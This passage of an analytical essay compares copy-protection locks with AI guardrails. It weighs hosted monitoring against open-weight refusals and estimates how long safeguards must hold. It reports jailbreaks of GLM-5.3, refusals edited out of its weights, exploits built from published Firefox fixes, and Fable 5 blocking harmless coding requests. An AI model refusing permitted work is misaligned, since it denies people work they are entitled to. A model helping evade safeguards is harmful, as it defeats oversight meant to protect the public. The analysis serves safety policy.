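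The owner's ability to undo a break varies just as much. A studio can't change discs it has already sold, but Apple can usually repair a phone with an update, and Anthropic can change what its servers require from Claude Code.

With open weights, the developer loses these options permanently, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. A recent example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in August 2026. In Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own guarded models. Anthropic was comparing itself with a competitor, but the point about open weights hardly depends on those percentages. The researchers also edited the refusals out of the weights,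 and the altered model could still do most of its normal work, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Training the model to refuse every harmful request in Anthropic's test would not have prevented that.

Schneier also expected that the law would not undo a break, because the DMCA is an American law and the internet has users in every country. Lawsuits have since stopped some developers, including a few abroad, but have rarely removed a tool that people had already copied.

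### One success against every try

People who say the attacker needs only one success usually assume that her failures have no consequences for her and that one success gets her everything she wants. Both assumptions are true of DVDs and open weights. With a DVD, she can fail a thousand times at home, and once she has extracted the film she never has to do it again.

They are less true of a PC game. The cracker has to find every check, so in that respect the publisher needs only one success. A forged client hash has to keep working, so a programmer who gets in one day may be locked out the next.

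Failures on a hosted model also leave a record. Unlike a DVD, the provider's server can send an alert when somebody tampers with it. In the same newsletter as his attack on copy protection, Schneier argued more generally that companies put too much effort into making their systems hard to break into, and that monitoring often works better and costs less than another barrier.

Anthropic relied on this when it released Fable 5. It suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It therefore tried to make each jailbreak either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and shut down any that succeeded. To do this, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, which it says hurts its relationship with them.

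Monitoring stops long attacks much more often than short ones. Suppose a provider detects 2% of harmful exchanges and closes the account each time. An attacker who needs 50 exchanges would finish undetected about 36% of the time, compared with 98% for an attacker who needs a single exchange.

### Six restrictions compared

The table applies each step of the argument to six restrictions. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, and they could differ for another phone or game.

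| Restriction | Can the attacker study and alter it? | Does one break spread to everyone? | Is the break permanent? | Is one success enough? | Does it fall too soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD lock | Yes | Yes | Yes, for discs already sold | Yes | Yes, since films sell for longer than it held |
| PC game lock | Yes, with much work | Yes, for that game | Yes, for that game | Nearly, but the crack must beat every check | No if it lasts several weeks; yes if it lasts hours |
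| Phone lock | Partly, since the chip hides its keys | Partly, depending on model and software version | Usually not | No, because updates close holes | Usually not |
| AI client check | The client, but not the server | Yes, until the provider changes the check | No | No, it has to work every day | Mostly yes, and pricing did more |
| Hosted guardrail | No, she can only send requests | Partly, and spreading it speeds up the repair | No, but she keeps the answers | For one answer, yes; for a long task, no | Depends on the harm |
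| Refusals in open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trained refusals in weights that anyone can download fit the argument better than anything Schneier or Doctorow wrote about, and guardrails on models that run on a company's servers fit it worst. People who reason from DVDs to AI models are therefore right about the refusals, but they need a different argument for the hosted guardrails.

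The record doesn't support Doctorow's timing, even for media. He said that people usually break DRM in minutes, sometimes in days and rarely in months. The DVD lock had lasted about three years, and the locks on both next-generation disc formats later lasted more than six months. These are famous cases and not a fair sample, so the typical lock may have been broken much sooner. But they show that a lock can last for years before someone breaks it.

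### Where hosted guardrails are still weak

Apple could shut out Beeper because it knew exactly what a message from a genuine iPhone should look like. Engineers can write rules for a valid credential and reject everything else, but they can't write such rules for requests in ordinary language, because customers can word a request in any number of ways.

A provider therefore can't check its guardrail against a complete list of what it should block. When it patches a jailbreak, it can show that the known version no longer works, but not that every rewording fails. It could avoid this problem by accepting only requests in a fixed form, such as a menu of approved questions, but few people would pay for a model like that.

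The other weakness is that a provider can't take back an answer by repairing its guardrail, just as a studio can't take back a film once someone has removed its copy protection. If an attacker got instructions for making a poison on Monday, a repair on Tuesday doesn't protect anyone from her.

How much this matters depends on how long the answer stays useful. A stolen browser exploit loses most of its value once people install a fix for the flaw, but instructions for making a poison keep working because defenders can't change the chemistry.

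### How soon is too soon?

Doctorow rejected a common defense of copy protection, that it is a speed bump which won't stop an expert but is enough for ordinary people. He argued that an ordinary person doesn't have to break the lock, because she can search for a copy that an expert has already unlocked. He added that "keeping an honest user honest is like keeping a tall user tall", and that the lock mostly gets in the way of people who meant no harm, like a mother he knew who couldn't copy her children's *Toy Story* DVD onto videotape.

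The complaint about honest users also applies to Fable 5, which blocked harmless coding requests. But the argument that other people can search for an unlocked copy applies only after an expert has made one. Research on Denuvo suggests that the first weeks without such a copy can be worth millions of dollars to a games publisher.

A digital restriction has to last as long as the thing it protects is worth protecting. For a PC game, that is about 12 weeks. A guardrail on a model's dangerous abilities has to last until people can get the same abilities freely elsewhere, usually from an open-weight model, because after that an attacker has no reason to jailbreak the guarded one.

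Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch combined many benchmarks into one score. Then, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better.

The table shows how much of that lead a guardrail would protect if it held for a given time after release and nobody repaired it. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks is four to seven months, so the last column repeats the calculation for seven months (about 210 days).

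| Guardrail holds for | Share of a 120-day lead | Share of a 210-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 3 weeks | 17.5% | 10% |
| 12 weeks | 70% | 40% |

A guardrail that holds for only three days fails too soon on either estimate of the lead. One that holds for twelve weeks covers most of the shorter lead and a large part of the longer one. Although it covers a smaller share of the longer lead, it keeps the ability from attackers for the same twelve weeks.

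Repairs make a much bigger difference than the length of the lead. Suppose outsiders break a guardrail after three weeks, the provider repairs it two days later, and this cycle repeats. Over 120 days, the guardrail would be broken five times, for ten days in total, and would protect about 92% of the lead. Without repairs, it would protect 17.5%. Refusals in open weights can never reach the higher figure, because the developer can't repair copies that people have downloaded.

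### How far behind open models are

Open models may lag closed ones by more than the estimated four months. Epoch generously counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled data. Requiring a strictly higher score would lengthen the lag to six months. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and that leading companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A guardrail that held for 12 weeks would cover about 35% of an eight-month lead.

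The lag also depends on the task. On short hacking exercises, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that neither result shows whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

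Later results are mixed. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.3 did much better. Kumari reports that it built working exploits for Google Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. On a wider set of cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

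All of these figures can change. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months for the period before October 2025, so the general gap had grown slightly by May 2026, while AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. The restrictions can also affect the lag. If a Chinese laboratory uses false accounts to train its open model on Claude's answers, it may catch up sooner, which would leave every guardrail on Claude less time to be useful.

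### When one success is enough

Measuring a guardrail by the share of the lead it protects assumes that harm falls roughly in proportion to misuse. This is reasonable for fraud or ordinary hacking, where each extra week of protection prevents some of the damage. It fails for the gravest harms. If one group needs only one set of answers to start a pandemic, it matters little that the guardrail held for 92% of the time.

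Delay by itself postpones the danger here but hardly reduces it. Suppose that once outsiders have a dangerous ability, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is 30.6%. If a guardrail keeps the ability from outsiders for the first 12 weeks, the chance over the same ten years falls to 30.0%.

The usual reply is that defenders can use the time to build defences. Suppose they can make the attack harmless 200 days after the model's release. Without the guardrail, the chance of a catastrophe before then is about 2.0%. With it, outsiders have the ability for only 116 of those days, and the chance is about 1.2%. The same 12 weeks now prevent about two fifths of the risk, so the value of a delay depends on the defences people build during it.

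Anthropic made this argument for restricting Mythos Preview to chosen partners. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to a similar model. If the Discord group's account is true, outsiders got past the partner list on the first day. But the group couldn't post the model online for others to use, and it reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. The restriction failed immediately by the usual measure, but it still achieved much of its purpose.

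Finding a flaw protects users only after somebody repairs it and they install the repair. Schneier complained in 2001 that people often didn't install them. Publishing a repair can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions, for roughly $1,000 each. An attack of this kind could read any file on the computer of someone who just opened a web page.

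The delay therefore has to cover the whole process. If defenders took 30 days to find a flaw, 40 to repair it and 60 to get the repair onto most machines, they would need 130 days, ten more than Epoch's average lead. They could shorten the most dangerous part by sending out repairs as soon as they publish them.

Some defenders will also be much slower than others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. A critic replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind. A software company with good engineers can do a lot in four months, while a hospital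 may still be waiting for an update from its equipment maker.

The lead may be too short for anyone to prepare defences against biological weapons. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a second-hand summary of an interview, reports that AISI's Geoffrey Irving sees safeguards and access limits as ways to gain time for other defences, such as pandemic preparedness, and that he thinks open models are already good enough to limit what access controls can achieve. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking, so the lead in biology could be longer or shorter. But a country would probably need years to improve air filtration in its public buildings or stockpile protective masks, and no published estimate of the lead is that long.
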